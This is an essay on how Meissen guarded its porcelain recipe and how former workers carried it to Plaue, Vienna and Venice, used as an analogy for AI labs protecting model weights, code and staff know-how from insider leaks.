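# Meissen's porcelain secret and the containment of insider knowledge at AI labs

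## What a porcelain factory and an AI lab keep secret

Hard-paste porcelain is a white, translucent ceramic made by firing kaolin, a white clay, at roughly 1,300 to 1,450 °C with a mineral that melts and binds the clay. Chinese potters had mastered it centuries before Europeans did. In 1710 Augustus the Strong, Elector of Saxony and King of Poland, founded the first European factory for it at Meissen, near Dresden. He tried to keep the method, which contemporaries called the arcanum, among a few trusted people. By about 1719 a second factory, in Vienna, could make hard-paste porcelain with the help of Meissen's former kiln master, according to the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *German and Austrian Porcelain in the Eighteenth Century*.

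AI labs have a similar problem. The people who know how to train a model can resign and join a competitor, and some of what a lab owns fits on a portable drive. The porcelain cases are over, so we can see how long each secret lasted. Whether they resemble the AI cases closely enough to teach us anything depends on exactly what the owners were trying to keep secret.

### Why courts wanted porcelain

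The historian Klein (2014) lists imported Chinese porcelain among the most expensive luxury goods in early modern Europe. By the seventeenth century, princes were avidly collecting it and paying for attempts to imitate it. Augustus was an extreme case. According to the New Statesman (2025), he gave the King of Prussia 600 dragoons in 1717 in exchange for 151 pieces of Chinese blue-and-white porcelain. He owned more than 20,000 Chinese and Japanese pieces by 1719 and 29,000 at his death in 1733, according to the Gardiner Museum's *Augustus the Strong*.

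Courts probably founded porcelain factories more for prestige than for profit. Martin argues in *The Philosopher's Stone* that porcelain was ruinously expensive to make, that almost none of the great eighteenth-century factories could survive without state money, and that courts wanted them as displays of princely power. When the Duke of Württemberg founded his own in 1753, he called a porcelain factory "an essential attribute of splendour and dignity" for a prince of his rank. Meissen may be an exception. American Scientist's *Meissen Chymistry* (2004) describes it as an economic success by 1713, though Queiroz and Agathopoulos, in *The Discovery of European Porcelain Technology*, date only its first significant sales to that year. Whether or not Meissen was profitable by then, a rival court might pay more for the secret than expected sales would justify.

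Owning porcelain did not reveal how to make it, and travelers' reports did not help much. Duarte Barbosa, a Portuguese official in India, wrote in 1516 that the Chinese ground up sea-snail shells and eggshells and buried the paste for eighty or a hundred years. The Dominican Gaspar da Cruz, who had been to China, corrected this in 1569, writing that the material was a soft white stone, or rather a hard clay, which workers beat, ground and laid in cisterns of water. His account was much nearer the truth, but as Martin points out, he still assumed that the paste came out of the ground ready to use. His readers would not have learned that it had to be mixed from two minerals.

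### A clay that resists heat and a flux that melts

Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, a Saxon nobleman and mathematician, approached the problem by building large burning lenses, which concentrated sunlight on a small spot and may have produced temperatures of 2,000 °C. *The German Polymath Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus* (Heimann, 2025) describes the key experiments. A pale clay from Colditz, in Saxony, would not melt even under the lens. When Tschirnhaus added a little alabaster, limestone or chalk, the clay became dense, hard and translucent, with a yellowish tint that led him to call it "wax porcelain." In a 1697 treatise, he wrote that flint and chalk are each very hard to melt alone but flow easily when combined in the right proportions.

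A mixture can melt at a lower temperature than any of its ingredients, which chemists now call eutectic behavior. Small additions lower the melting point roughly in proportion to their share of the mixture.

Porcelain paste must melt only partly, because it slumps into glass if it melts completely and stays porous and opaque if it doesn't melt at all. The kaolin holds the shape of the pot while the flux turns to glass around it and lets light through. The Jesuit François Xavier d'Entrecolles reported from the kilns of Jingdezhen that Chinese potters called the kaolin the "bone" and the flux the "flesh."

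American Scientist gives the chemistry. Kaolin is mostly kaolinite, Al₂O₃·2SiO₂·2H₂O. Heat drives off the water and then some of the silica, and what remains forms needle-like crystals of mullite, 3Al₂O₃·2SiO₂. Balancing the formulas shows how much silica comes loose:

3(Al₂O₃·2SiO₂) → 3Al₂O₃·2SiO₂ + 4SiO₂

Two thirds of the silica in the clay ends up outside the mullite. Glassy silica cements the mullite needles together, and this combination gives porcelain its special qualities.

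The Saxon recipe is short. Gottfried Pabst von Ohain, a mining official who worked with Tschirnhaus, recorded it in a manuscript of 1720–21: nine parts of well-washed Colditz clay, nine parts of a white earth from near Aue that was almost pure kaolin, and three parts of alabaster, the flux. Each clay therefore makes up 43 percent of the paste, and the alabaster 14 percent. Laboratory notes from January 1708, some months before the Aue kaolin arrived, already show a similar share of alabaster. The four best of seven trial pastes contained 10 to 12.5 percent, and the rest was Colditz clay.

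Historians still dispute who invented Meissen porcelain. Heimann credits Tschirnhaus, who died in October 1708. Klein credits Tschirnhaus's assistant Johann Friedrich Böttger, an alchemist whom Augustus held captive, but says Tschirnhaus made the most important early contributions. Martin thinks the two men probably deserve joint credit, and that the case against Böttger relies on a false contrast between the scientist and the alchemist.

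### Why the ratio was useless by itself

Anyone could memorize 9:9:3 in a few seconds and walk out of a guarded castle with it. What could that person then have made?

White porcelain required the right clay. The Colditz clay contained iron oxide, which gave the early samples a yellowish tint. The Aue kaolin contained very little, and Heimann considers that purity crucial to the whiteness. Someone who left for another country and measured out nine parts of the local clay would have been following a different recipe without knowing it. Meissen's own staff had a milder version of the same problem. Klein describes how the arcanists, the men whom factories employed for their knowledge of the secret, kept testing raw materials from different deposits and adjusting the proportions, so the knowledge that stayed useful was how to work out a ratio for each new clay.

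The kiln was a separate obstacle. In February 1694 Tschirnhaus wrote to the philosopher Leibniz that his samples succeeded under the burning lens, but that the fire at the glassworks might be too weak to repeat them. It was too weak, and no furnace available to him could heat a chamber big enough for a vessel to the temperature the lens reached on a small spot. Queiroz and Agathopoulos recount that Augustus overcame this by having metalworkers from the Freiberg mining district hired in 1706, because they understood furnaces, and that in 1707 three cellar vaults in the Dresden fortifications became a halfway stage between laboratory and factory. According to Meissen's *Firing*, the factory still has to match the composition of the paste to the firing to get the right results. The ware goes through a first firing at about 950 °C and a second at up to 1,400 °C, during which it loses about a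 sixth of its volume.

The secret also included practical knowledge, and here the recipe's use of alabaster was a fault. Alabaster is calcium sulfate, which gives off gas above about 1,000 °C. By then the paste is dense, so the trapped gas bloats the pot and cracks it. Limestone finishes giving off gas at about 850 °C, while the pores are still open. Heimann dates Meissen's change from alabaster to limestone to 1710, and a further change, to a feldspar-rich rock, to about 1720. On that dating, Pabst von Ohain's recipe was about ten years out of date when he wrote it down, and a spy who copied it would have had a genuine secret but made cracked pots.

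Other makers had the opposite problem. Owen notes that some experimental pastes for early British porcelain melted so much that they sagged at peak temperature, so controlling the kiln mattered as much as the recipe. Meissen itself still had trouble with firing after twenty years of work. Many of the large porcelain animals it made for Augustus in the 1730s have fire cracks, according to the Metropolitan Museum of Art.

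The inventors' own timetable is a useful benchmark. Even with the notes, clay, furnaces and royal backing, they needed about five years to get from good trial pieces in 1708 to significant sales in 1713.

### What an AI lab holds

An AI lab has to protect its model weights, its code and documents, and its training know-how. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with the weight files and suitable hardware can run a copy of the model. Code and documents include the training programs, the settings for each run, the scripts that prepare the data, and the reports on what worked. Training know-how is the experience needed to use all of this, such as knowing which data to leave out, which promising ideas have already failed, and what a training run looks like shortly before it goes wrong. Some of this know-how is in the documents, but a good deal of it is only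 in people's heads.

| | Can someone copy it as a file? | Can a person who leaves remember it? | Is it usable without large computing resources? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | No | Partly: running a large model takes a server with several AI chips, far less than training it took |
| Code and documents | Yes | The main ideas and a few settings, not the full text | For study and small experiments, yes; for training a leading model, no |
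| Training know-how | Only the part that someone has written down | Yes | For giving advice, yes; for applying it at full scale, no |

The first row worries people because a model's weights are easy to carry. A trillion weights, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which no one could memorize but which fits on a drive small enough for a coat pocket. The access controls that labs place around weights can stop a file from leaving, but they can't control what an engineer remembers.

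The match with porcelain is uneven. A lab's documents resemble the written recipe, and its experienced staff resemble the arcanists and the kiln master. Large computing clusters are something like the kiln, except that a newcomer with money can rent one. Weights have no good counterpart. The nearest is a finished cup, but Augustus could not learn from 20,000 finished cups how to make another. A copy of the weights immediately does whatever the original does, even if the person running it doesn't understand how it was trained. A thief still can't learn from the weights how to train a better successor, and so gets the product without most of the craft. The porcelain cases should therefore be more relevant to documents and departing staff than to stolen weights.

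### Tacit knowledge and the laser that nobody could build from papers

Tacit knowledge, a term from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, is skill that people have but cannot fully write down. The classic study of how it spreads is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins. He traced how a new gas laser passed between laboratories after a Canadian defense laboratory first operated it in 1968 and kept it classified until announcing it in 1970. By the summer of 1971 he had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at five North American laboratories from which the technique had come.

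The laser was cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version could put together another in a few days. Much had also been written about it. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, even with unpublished internal reports, and several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Four of the twelve transfers he mapped involved a person moving for a longer period. Having the information was not enough to pass it on, either. Twice he heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built the laser.

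Part of the trouble was that the experts did not know which details mattered. One laboratory's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which everyone at the time thought unimportant. Another source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one recipient found impossible. But a second British group filed the electrodes roughly into shape by hand, an American group used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked.

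People who cite the study tend to forget that some of this knowledge was deliberately withheld rather than tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains "always enough to show that you've done it" and never enough for anyone else to follow. Other scientists admitted to answering a visitor's questions truthfully while volunteering nothing. Collins also allows that a laboratory might reinvent the device without reading anything about it, and concedes that a new, experimental field suits his thesis unusually well. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) reports that Western physicists first managed to repeat Russian measurements on sapphire in 1999, some twenty years after the originals. He attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

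It is unclear how far this applies to AI. The exact arrangement of a laser's wires and electrodes matters in ways that people may not have noticed. A copied program is identical to the original, including its settings, so files may contain a larger share of the know-how in AI. But the settings that worked for one model and one cluster may not work for the next, and someone has to know how to find new ones, much as the arcanists did with each load of clay.

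The cases themselves have to settle it, and the same four questions apply to each:

1. What left? It might be a finished product, a written recipe, a file or a skill, and it might be only part of the secret.
2. Who carried it?
3. What else did the receiver need? For porcelain that meant clay, kilns and money, and often a second person who knew the part that the first did not. For AI it means chips, data and colleagues.
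4. How long was it until a working rival existed? The clock starts when the knowledge leaves and stops when the receiver can make the thing dependably, which may be years after the first good sample.

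## How Meissen guarded its recipe after 1710

Augustus founded the porcelain factory in Dresden, the seat of his court, and moved it out of the city within five months. According to Meissen's own history, production began on 6 June 1710 at the Albrechtsburg, a medieval castle in the town of Meissen. The castle had been empty, and according to museum-digital, an online catalog of museum collections, its position protected the production secrets well. The Frick Collection attributes the move to the king's determination to keep the formula secret.

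According to Bucher's *Geschichte der technischen Künste*, an 1893 German history of the crafts, the management could shut in and watch everyone involved in the work at the castle. All officials and workers also had to swear an oath. Bucher thought these measures had failed, because workers ran away despite every precaution and ban.

The castle did not contain the whole secret, because Böttger, the only person who knew all of it, stayed in Dresden and rarely visited the factory. Some finishing work was also done abroad. In 1712 the factory had ten glass cutters working for it in Bohemia, more than in Dresden and Meissen together. They polished and engraved red stoneware, a hard, opaque ceramic that the Dresden laboratory had developed before white porcelain and that made up most of the early output. The cutters did not need to know any recipe, so they posed a much smaller risk than Böttger.

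Secrecy had already lost the enterprise some sales before the move. Böttger sent red stoneware worth about 4,000 thalers to the Leipzig Easter fair of 1710. Bucher quotes a complaint, from a report on the fair, that the goods were unknown because the workshop had made them in secret, so neither nobles nor merchants had been able to talk or write about them. Saxon buyers showed little interest, and half the stock sold, mostly to curious foreigners.

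### The captive who knew everything

Augustus had seized Böttger in 1701, years before there was any porcelain to protect, because he believed Böttger could make gold. According to Heimann, the court first kept him in the basement of the viceregent's palace in Dresden, and he tried several times to escape from Saxony. When Swedish troops invaded in 1706, officials hid him for a year in Königstein fortress, along with three miners posing as his servants. He regained his personal freedom in 1714 but still could not leave Saxony. Bucher dates the end of his captivity to 1715, the year Augustus gave him a free hand with the factory.

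Confinement kept Böttger in the country for about thirteen years, but it didn't make him careful. Bucher lists accusations that he didn't know how to keep discipline, told secrets to untrustworthy people, and even helped some employees escape. Soon after his release he reportedly began secret negotiations with Berlin, the city he had fled as a young man. The Saxon authorities found out and arrested him in 1719, and he died on 13 March of that year, worn out by drink. His enemies may have exaggerated his indiscretion, but the arrest suggests that the authorities took the Berlin negotiations seriously.

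### One man for the paste, another for the glaze and the kiln

The king ordered Böttger to share what he knew, but in two parts. According to Klein, the physician Jacob Bartholomäi knew the recipe for the paste, and another physician, Heinrich Wilhelm Nehmitz, was responsible for glazing and firing. This is an early case of compartmentalization, dividing a secret so that each person knows only the part needed for their job.

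The split was sensible because neither part was easy to work out from the other. Tschirnhaus had found this out in 1699, when he had potters and glassmakers in Dresden fire some white, unglazed vessels and then gave up. Johann Melchior Steinbrück, who managed Tschirnhaus's estate at the time and later became an inspector at the factory, guessed that he stopped because he did not know how to make the glaze. A rival who bribed only Bartholomäi might have had the same problem.

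In practice several other people knew part of the secret, and the two physicians may have known more than their own halves. According to Heimann, handwriting analysis shows that Bartholomäi wrote the laboratory notes of January 1708, so he already knew, two years before the factory existed, how the trial pastes had fired. Pabst von Ohain knew the paste well enough to write it down in 1720–21. On his deathbed, Tschirnhaus gave Pabst von Ohain a sealed black box of documents, which later turned up among Böttger's possessions. Heimann suspects that Böttger stole the papers, but a factory official reported in January 1719 that Steinbrück had brought Tschirnhaus's written knowledge to Böttger. Either way, papers that were probably about porcelain had passed through several hands.

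The purchasing records were another weak point. Klein notes that the factory's board ordered and paid for the raw materials for both paste and glaze, although it did not know the recipes. An official who saw the orders would have known the ingredients, but not their proportions or how to fire them. A rival who obtained the list would still have had a lot to find out, but it would have saved them years of testing minerals at random.

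Promotions also broke down the division, because the factory needed someone to run the whole process, and that person had to learn both halves. Samuel Stölzel was 21 when he joined the work in 1707 as a "beater and burner", breaking up raw materials and tending fires. By 1719, according to Meissen's *300 Years Swords Anniversary*, he had risen to arcanist and head master, a job that covered preparing the paste, firing and glazing.

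Keeping the number of arcanists down created a risk that the knowledge would die with them. Klein reports that officials were already discussing this in 1704 and suggested employing two arcanists, because the unhealthy work might kill one early. Each extra person made the secret less likely to be lost but more likely to leak. Until a reform in 1731, Meissen left the recipes as the private property of its arcanists, so it was badly exposed to losing them. It did lose the exact composition of its early red stoneware, which Heimann says the factory's technical director, William Funk, had to rediscover by experiment in 1919.

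### Clay that left the country and workers who went unpaid

Bucher reports that smugglers got the white clay from near Aue, known as "Schnorr's earth", out of Saxony despite the bans. The clay was heavy and came from a known place, which might have made it the easiest part of the secret to guard. But it belonged to a private landowner, Veit Hans Schnorr, and people had been using it as hair powder before Böttger's laboratory took an interest in it.

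Even so, a shortage of suitable clay may have held rivals back more than the oaths did. In Bucher's account, one porcelain factory after another hired runaways from Meissen who either could not do what they had promised or soon left for a better offer. Augustus could restrict what left Saxony, but not the use of kaolin found elsewhere. Production outside Saxony grew rapidly only when new deposits became available, above all the one near Passau in Bavaria.

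The factory's lack of money probably made its guards less useful, since trained workers could leave when there were no funds to keep them busy. In 1710, the factory's first year, Böttger complained that most of them had left for this reason. Augustus was paying for the Polish crown, a lavish court, new buildings and a war, and cash for the factory was slow to arrive. Böttger and two of the directors had to advance 400 thalers each to have enough goods for the Leipzig fair that spring. Böttger made the shortage worse by treating the factory's cash as his own.

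### Samuel Kempe and the red stoneware of Plaue

The first serious leak came to light in about 1713, when the factory's finances were at their worst. Samuel Kempe, who had worked for Tschirnhaus and Böttger in the Dresden laboratory, appeared in Berlin and offered his knowledge of mining. When Prussian officials discovered where he had worked before, they saw an opportunity to set up a competitor. A courtier named von Görne founded one at Plaue, a small town on the river Havel west of Berlin.

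Kempe could not make the stoneware himself, and Plaue succeeded only after Görne brought in other experienced people. In 1715 Böttger had an assistant named Mehlhorn take a job at Plaue to find out how far the Prussians had got. Mehlhorn came back and reported that their red stoneware was fairly good and somewhat like Meissen's. They couldn't make the black glaze that Meissen put on some of its red ware and had no idea how to make white porcelain.

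Görne offered to sell Augustus the factory that year, which would have ended the competition, but Augustus refused on Böttger's advice. The advice seems to have been sound. Bucher says that the "Brandenburg porcelain" Görne sent to the Leipzig autumn fair of 1715 was heavy, badly shaped and expensive, and that few people liked it. The work must have improved later, since Meissen hired two good workers away from Plaue in 1718. But Plaue never covered its costs, and Bucher thinks production stopped in 1719. He dismisses a record of its goods at the Leipzig fair of 1729 as a slip of the pen.

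The red stoneware was much easier to copy than white porcelain. Heimann, drawing on Pabst von Ohain's notes, puts its composition at about 88 percent red clay and 12 percent purified Colditz clay. He estimates that it needed firing at 1,200 to 1,300 °C, which the kilns of the time could just reach. Plaue therefore needed neither the rare white clay nor the hotter kilns that Augustus's metalworkers had spent years building.

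Kempe may also have been a convicted thief. On 14 October 1708, three days after Tschirnhaus died, Böttger wrote to the viceregent that a laboratory servant named Samuel Kämpfe had stolen a porcelain cup that Tschirnhaus had made himself, along with some gold coins and other valuables. Heimann, who tells the story, says that the authorities soon caught Kämpfe and imprisoned him for five years in Sonnenstein Castle, near Pirna, but never found the cup.

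Kämpfe and Kempe were probably the same man. Bucher lists a Samuel Kämpffe among the workers in the Dresden laboratory, says that he later helped to set up Plaue, and gives "Kempe" as another spelling of his name. Heimann's thief has the same first name, nearly the same surname and the same workplace. A five-year sentence from October 1708 would have ended in October 1713, the year in which Bucher says Görne founded Plaue. That leaves only a few weeks for him to reach Berlin and for officials there to look into his past. He may have been released a little early, or Plaue may have started a little later than Bucher thought; Görne did not sign a partnership with its manager, a painter named David Pennewitz, until 1714. Neither Bucher nor Heimann connects the theft with Plaue, so this identification is an inference from the name, the workplace and the dates.

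If so, it explains why Kempe was of so little use. He would have been in prison since October 1708, and would have missed most of the work on the glaze and all of the factory's early production. He could tell Berlin only what a servant had seen of the laboratory five years earlier, when red stoneware was its main success.

It also means that none of the controls at the castle applied to him. He had left before Augustus chose the building, the workers took their oath and Böttger divided the recipe. His punishment was severe, but it was for stealing a cup, not for anything he knew. After five years in Sonnenstein, he can't have felt that he owed the Saxon court his silence.

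Only some knowledge of red stoneware therefore left Saxony, and the recipient also needed other skilled workers. The first goods reached Leipzig about two years after Kempe arrived in Berlin, or seven years after Kämpfe's arrest if Kempe and Kämpfe were the same man. Plaue never produced white porcelain.

### How long can a small group keep a secret?

Some arithmetic helps to show what Meissen gained by limiting the number of people who knew the recipe. Suppose that *n* people each know the whole secret, and that each of them leaks it with probability *p* in any given year, independently of the others. The probability that nobody has leaked it after *t* years is

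(1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

If *p* is 1 percent, the probability that ten people keep the secret for ten years is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. For five hundred people over a single year, it is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows what *p* was at Meissen, but they show how quickly the odds fall as the group grows, even when each member is 99 percent reliable each year.

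Suppose instead that the ten people are split into two groups of five, each group knows half of the recipe, and a rival needs both halves. Each group has a 0.99^50, or 60.5 percent, chance of keeping its half secret for ten years, and so a 39.5 percent chance of leaking it. The chance that both groups leak is 0.395 × 0.395, or about 16 percent. The secret therefore has an 84 percent chance of surviving, up from 37 percent without the split.

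The table adds an arrangement like Meissen's, in which two people each know one half and a third knows everything. It also shows what happens if *p* rises to 5 percent.

| Who knows what | Chance that the secret survives ten years, *p* = 1% | Same, *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people, each knowing the whole | 37% | 0.6% |
| Two groups of five, each knowing half | 84% | 15% |
| Three people, each knowing the whole | 74% | 21% |
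| One person for each half, and one who knows the whole | 90% | 50% |

Dividing the recipe between Bartholomäi and Nehmitz made each of them much less dangerous, but it did not reduce the risk from Böttger, who knew everything and by 1719 was under arrest for talking to Berlin. At 1 percent, more than nine tenths of the remaining risk comes from him, so the arrangement is excellent only on paper. Meissen could not simply have done without such a person, at least at first, because somebody had to work out whether the paste, the glaze or the fire had caused a batch to fail.

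The formula also underestimates the risk if its user leaves anyone out of *n*, which has to cover everyone who has ever learned the secret. That includes Kempe, who was no longer on anyone's payroll, Pabst von Ohain, and anyone who read the papers in the black box. In another respect the model overstates the risk, because it treats the secret as lost as soon as someone leaks it. Plaue had a man from the original laboratory and still could not make porcelain.

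I would trust the assumption of independence least. People who work together hear about the same job offers, and someone who has already left knows which former colleagues to approach. If the first person to defect from either group always brings someone from the other, any one departure gives the rival both halves of the recipe, and the secret's chance of survival drops from 84 percent back to 37. A recruiter who knew what he needed could get the same result by approaching one person from each group, as Vienna's did from 1717.

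Grievances do even more damage because they raise *p* for everybody at once. If unpaid wages raise it from 1 percent to 5, the chance that the two groups of five keep the secret falls from 84 percent to 15 percent. Ten contented people who all know the whole recipe would have a better chance. By this reckoning, paying the workers on time could have protected the recipe better than dividing it did. Some of Meissen's controls may have made a leak more likely. Confining people to a castle makes it harder for them to leave, but it also gives them a reason to want to. Böttger, whom Augustus guarded most closely, ended up negotiating with Berlin.

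## The Meissen workers who went to Vienna, 1717–1720

Böttger's talks with Berlin ended with his arrest in 1719. By then Meissen's kiln master was probably already working in Vienna for Claudius Innocentius du Paquier, who had been recruiting from the Saxon factory since 1717. Du Paquier was a court official with no known training in ceramics. From 1705 he held a post that allowed him to stand in for an absent general at court and in the Council of War (Grümayer, *Chinoise Blaumalerei der Wiener Porzellanmanufaktur von 1718–1820*, 2009). He first tried to make something like porcelain in 1716 and failed, according to Stein Collectors International's *German Porcelain Steins of the 18th Century* (1991).

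Imperial policy favored du Paquier. Claudia Lehner-Jobst writes in Koja's 2025 exhibition catalog, *Marvellous Science*, that in June 1717 Emperor Charles VI promised privileges to "masters at home and from abroad" who would help set up manufactories in the Habsburg lands. According to one story, du Paquier traveled secretly to Meissen that year, and a billiards player named Dupain and a musician named La France put him in touch with Böttger, who told him how to make porcelain. Grümayer repeats this cautiously. If it is true, Böttger's explanation did du Paquier little good, since he went on to hire one person after another who had worked for Böttger.

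### Hunger and his letters to Saxony

The first was Christoph Conrad Hunger, a goldsmith, gilder and enameller from Thuringia. On 29 September 1717 Augustus gave Hunger and Johann George Mehlhorn, an experienced assistant of Böttger's, 300 thalers for inventing a way to apply blue to porcelain. Hunger was in Vienna before the end of October. Count Damian Hugo von Virmont, the emperor's envoy in Dresden, had recruited him, and du Paquier made him a partner in the business.

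Hunger's main selling point was his claim that Böttger had told him the recipe for the paste. In Stein Collectors International's account, Böttger was drunk at the time, which is believable given his reputation for indiscretion. But Hunger was a decorator, and a decorator at Meissen had no need to know either half of the divided recipe. Even if Böttger had named every ingredient, Hunger would have had no practice in preparing or firing the paste.

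He did know the most important craftsmen in Saxony, and he wrote to them from Vienna to ask about materials and where to get them. On 6 May 1718 he asked Mehlhorn to leave Saxony with one or two Meissen workers and a quantity of cobalt blue, and to reach Vienna within three weeks. Mehlhorn was probably the man Böttger had sent to spy on the Prussian factory at Plaue three years earlier, but he lost his nerve and stayed in Saxony.

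In the same letter, Hunger asked Mehlhorn to pick up a small barrel of kaolin on the way, at Passau on the Danube. Hunger later said that he and du Paquier had searched around Vienna and in Hungary and Bohemia for more than a year before they found this clay. But he had been in Vienna for only about seven months when he wrote to Mehlhorn, so either du Paquier had started looking before Hunger arrived, or Hunger exaggerated. They had found a source of kaolin outside Saxony that Augustus could not cut off with a ban.

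### A privilege without money and a kiln on paper

There was a reason for Hunger's deadline. On 27 May 1718, exactly three weeks after he wrote, Charles VI signed a privilege that gave du Paquier and his three partners the right to make porcelain for twenty-five years. The text mentions "danger and great expenses", which the emperor left the partners to bear. Martin Becker, who put up most of the money, withdrew in 1719 under pressure from his creditors.

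To get the privilege, du Paquier had to show that he could make porcelain. Stein Collectors International reports that he and Hunger made several samples of real hard-paste porcelain in 1718, before the emperor signed the privilege. They may have done so, but regular production could not begin until more help came from Meissen.

Some of that help came from Just Friedrich Tiemann, Böttger's half-brother, who brought drawings of the Meissen kilns, for which du Paquier paid him fifty thalers. Grümayer dates Tiemann's arrival to the spring of 1718, while Koja's catalog gives August. If he arrived in August, du Paquier obtained his privilege before he had plans for a Meissen-type kiln, and must have fired any earlier samples in another kind.

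Meissen had tried to prevent drawings like Tiemann's. In 1711 the factory had issued strict instructions not to disclose the design of the new, larger kilns or the composition of the paste, or to put either on paper. The instructions were aimed above all at the men who prepared the paste and those who fired it.

Fifty thalers was a low price for something that had taken Augustus's metalworkers years to develop. The first kilns hot enough for porcelain were small half-cylinders lying on their sides, with little room for the ware. The workers set each piece in a protective case and burned wood with as little smoke as possible to avoid blackening the white pots. Through test holes, they watched small clay cones that lost their shape at the right temperature. A drawing could show a builder the chamber's shape and the position of the holes, but it would have been much less help to someone who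 had to keep the fire clean for hours and decide when to stop.

### Stöltzel gets the factory working

Du Paquier went back to Saxony for someone who could do both. Dupain, the billiards player, introduced him to Samuel Stöltzel (also spelled Stölzel), the former beater and burner who had become Meissen's arcanist and head master. Du Paquier offered him 1,000 thalers, free lodging and his own carriage. Stöltzel probably began work in Vienna in January 1719.

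The offer was twenty times what du Paquier had paid for the kiln drawings, which seems reasonable for a man who knew both halves of Meissen's divided recipe. The oldest surviving written recipe for Meissen's paste is in his handwriting and dates from 1712, a year after the ban on writing down such recipes, though he may have had permission.

His motives for leaving are less certain, but the money was presumably the main attraction.

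Stöltzel arranged to import enough of Schnorr's earth, the kaolin from near Aue that Meissen used. Grümayer calls this a serious breach of the arcanum. Stöltzel also improved the paste, and the factory improved its kilns. The Metropolitan Museum of Art dates Vienna's first hard-paste porcelain to about 1719, which fits this account, and the factory was exporting before the end of that year. In a letter to the secretary of the Saxon legation in Vienna, Meissen's inspector Steinbrück mentioned "whole batches" going to Hungary and Turkey. Some Vienna porcelain also went to Constantinople among the emperor's gifts to the sultan, which were presented by Virmont, the ambassador who had hired Hunger away from Saxony.

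Vienna therefore had a working rival about two years after Hunger arrived, but less than a year after Stöltzel did. The inventors had needed about five years to get from good trial pieces to significant sales. Part of Vienna's advantage was knowing that porcelain could be made, and Hunger could have told du Paquier this. The drawings had also been in Vienna since 1718 at the latest. The change came in 1719, when Stöltzel, who had done the work himself, arrived and sent for clay he already knew how to use.

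### Stöltzel leaves with a painter

Hunger and Stöltzel hated each other. Each wanted to keep what he knew to himself and tried to damage the other's reputation. This was a serious problem for a factory with only two experts, particularly while its main investor was pulling out. Du Paquier seems to have been unable to pay Stöltzel what he had promised, or at least what Stöltzel expected.

In the spring of 1720 Stöltzel fled back to Saxony. Grümayer thinks the quarrel and the money drove him out, and that Christian Anacker, the legation secretary Steinbrück had written to, may have encouraged and helped him. To avoid looking like too much of a traitor when he got home, Stöltzel spoiled the Vienna factory's stock of paste and took with him some of the pieces he had made there. A report to Augustus of 22 May 1720 describes small bowls and cups that the historian Otto Walcha identified as these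 pieces.

He also brought Johann Gregorius Höroldt, a painter in his early twenties whom du Paquier had hired the year before. They reached Meissen on 12 April 1720. Höroldt was more useful to Meissen than the cups, because he had worked in du Paquier's factory when it was ahead of Meissen in developing colors. During the 1720s Meissen developed an extensive new range of enamel colors and became known for scenes of an imaginary China. Höroldt was responsible for much of this, and in 1723 Augustus appointed him court painter.

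Meissen took Stöltzel back as well, and he was still doing important work for the factory years later. If the court had punished him severely, it would have lost its best kiln master a second time and discouraged anyone else in Vienna from coming home.

Hunger left in the same year, so du Paquier had lost three of his best workers within months. Yet in 1721 du Paquier moved the factory to a larger building and increased the staff to twenty. Grümayer infers that by then he understood the arcanum and the technical side of the work himself. Stöltzel had wasted some of du Paquier's materials and time by spoiling the paste, but his fifteen months in Vienna had apparently been long enough for others to learn from him.

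### Hunger in Venice

Hunger went to Venice with the help of the Venetian ambassador, Priuli. Francesco Vezzi, a wealthy goldsmith who had visited Vienna in 1719 and probably met Hunger there, was founding a porcelain factory. Hunger became a partner in 1721. The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Teapot*, a catalog entry for one of the Vezzi factory's products, credits him with providing the technical expertise for what became the third factory in Europe to make hard-paste porcelain.

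This is surprising, given how little he had achieved in Vienna before Stöltzel came. He may have learned the craft by working in the same factory as Stöltzel, despite their quarrel. Or he may still have depended on other people, since Vezzi employed more than one technician with experience of the northern factories.

The Vezzi factory in Venice certainly depended on Saxon clay. Hunger left Venice in 1724 and returned to Meissen in 1727, which seems to have ended the factory's supply of kaolin from Saxony. The factory closed that year, after seven years of production, only partly because of the clay. An agreement between Vezzi and his son, who ran the factory, also canceled the son's debts on condition that he destroy the kilns. Fewer than 200 pieces of the factory's porcelain are thought to survive.

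Turin is a clearer case of having the recipe but not the clay. Jakob Helchis brought the secret there from du Paquier's factory in 1742, according to *XRF Characterization of XVIII Century Piedmontese Porcelains from the Palazzo Madama Museum*. The Rossetti pottery already had a royal license to make porcelain, but it could not get kaolin and never went beyond experiments.

### Did Vienna steal the recipe?

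The Frick Collection says that Stöltzel brought the paste recipe with him from Meissen. Sturm-Bednarczyk disagrees, writing in *The Early Viennese Porcelain of Claudius Innocentius du Paquier* (2005) that the recipe "was not stolen from Meissen as it is always assumed", because Vienna used a different chemical compound. The Metropolitan Museum of Art describes the two factories' porcelain as "quite similar", but pastes with different fluxes can look much alike after firing, so the resemblance doesn't settle whether the recipe came from Meissen.

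The disagreement centers on the flux. In 1719 Meissen was using alabaster or, on Heimann's dating, limestone, both calcium compounds. The porcelain scholar Arnold Busson argued that Stöltzel developed a paste in Vienna that used a potassium-rich feldspar instead. In 1995 Busson stated flatly that du Paquier's porcelain was feldspar porcelain, citing tests at the University of Erlangen's institute for glass and ceramics. The change would have had a practical benefit, because cobalt blue is less likely to run on a feldspar paste. Grümayer thinks Sturm-Bednarczyk took her view from Busson, so her agreement with him shouldn't count as a second independent finding.

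Tests of this kind are good evidence about the pieces tested, but the argument is about what Stöltzel mixed in 1719 and 1720. The earliest pieces are hard to identify because Du Paquier ran the factory until 1744 and did not mark his wares. A feldspar teapot from the 1730s would show only what the factory was doing by then.

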